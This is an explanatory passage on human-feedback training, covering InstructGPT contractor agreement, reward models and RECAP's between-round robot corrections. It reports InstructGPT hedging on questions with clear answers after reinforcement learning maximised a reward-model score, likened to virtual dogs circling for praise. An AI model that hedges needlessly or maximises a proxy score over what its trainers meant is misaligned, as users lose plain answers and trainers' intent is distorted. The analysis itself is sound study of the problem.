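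Using different judges is not a serious problem in itself. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Reward models predicted the rankings of contractors they had learned from with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6 percent. Different people may also make different mistakes, but the contractors all followed the same instructions and so could share the researchers' mistakes. They also had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer wanted.

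A more serious problem is that the judges did not follow the learner as it changed. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. A contractor who ranks a modest answer above an overconfident one may mean "a little less sure of yourself", but the reward model turns this preference into a score, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to maximize it. The people who trained virtual dogs in Ho and colleagues' experiments had the same problem when their praise gave the dogs an incentive to walk in circles.

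A teacher who saw the hedging increase could start to prefer direct answers. InstructGPT's contractors had little chance to do this, because most of the answers they ranked came from models trained only on demonstrations. Developers can collect new rankings after each round of reinforcement learning, but this takes more human work. An automatic check would not detect the change unless someone had designed it to measure hedging.

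In RECAP, people label new attempts in every round, so they judge new behaviour. But the robot does not learn during a round. An expert who corrects its grip on the first attempt may see the same mistake hundreds of times before the developers retrain the robot. The expert can find out whether the correction worked only after that retraining.
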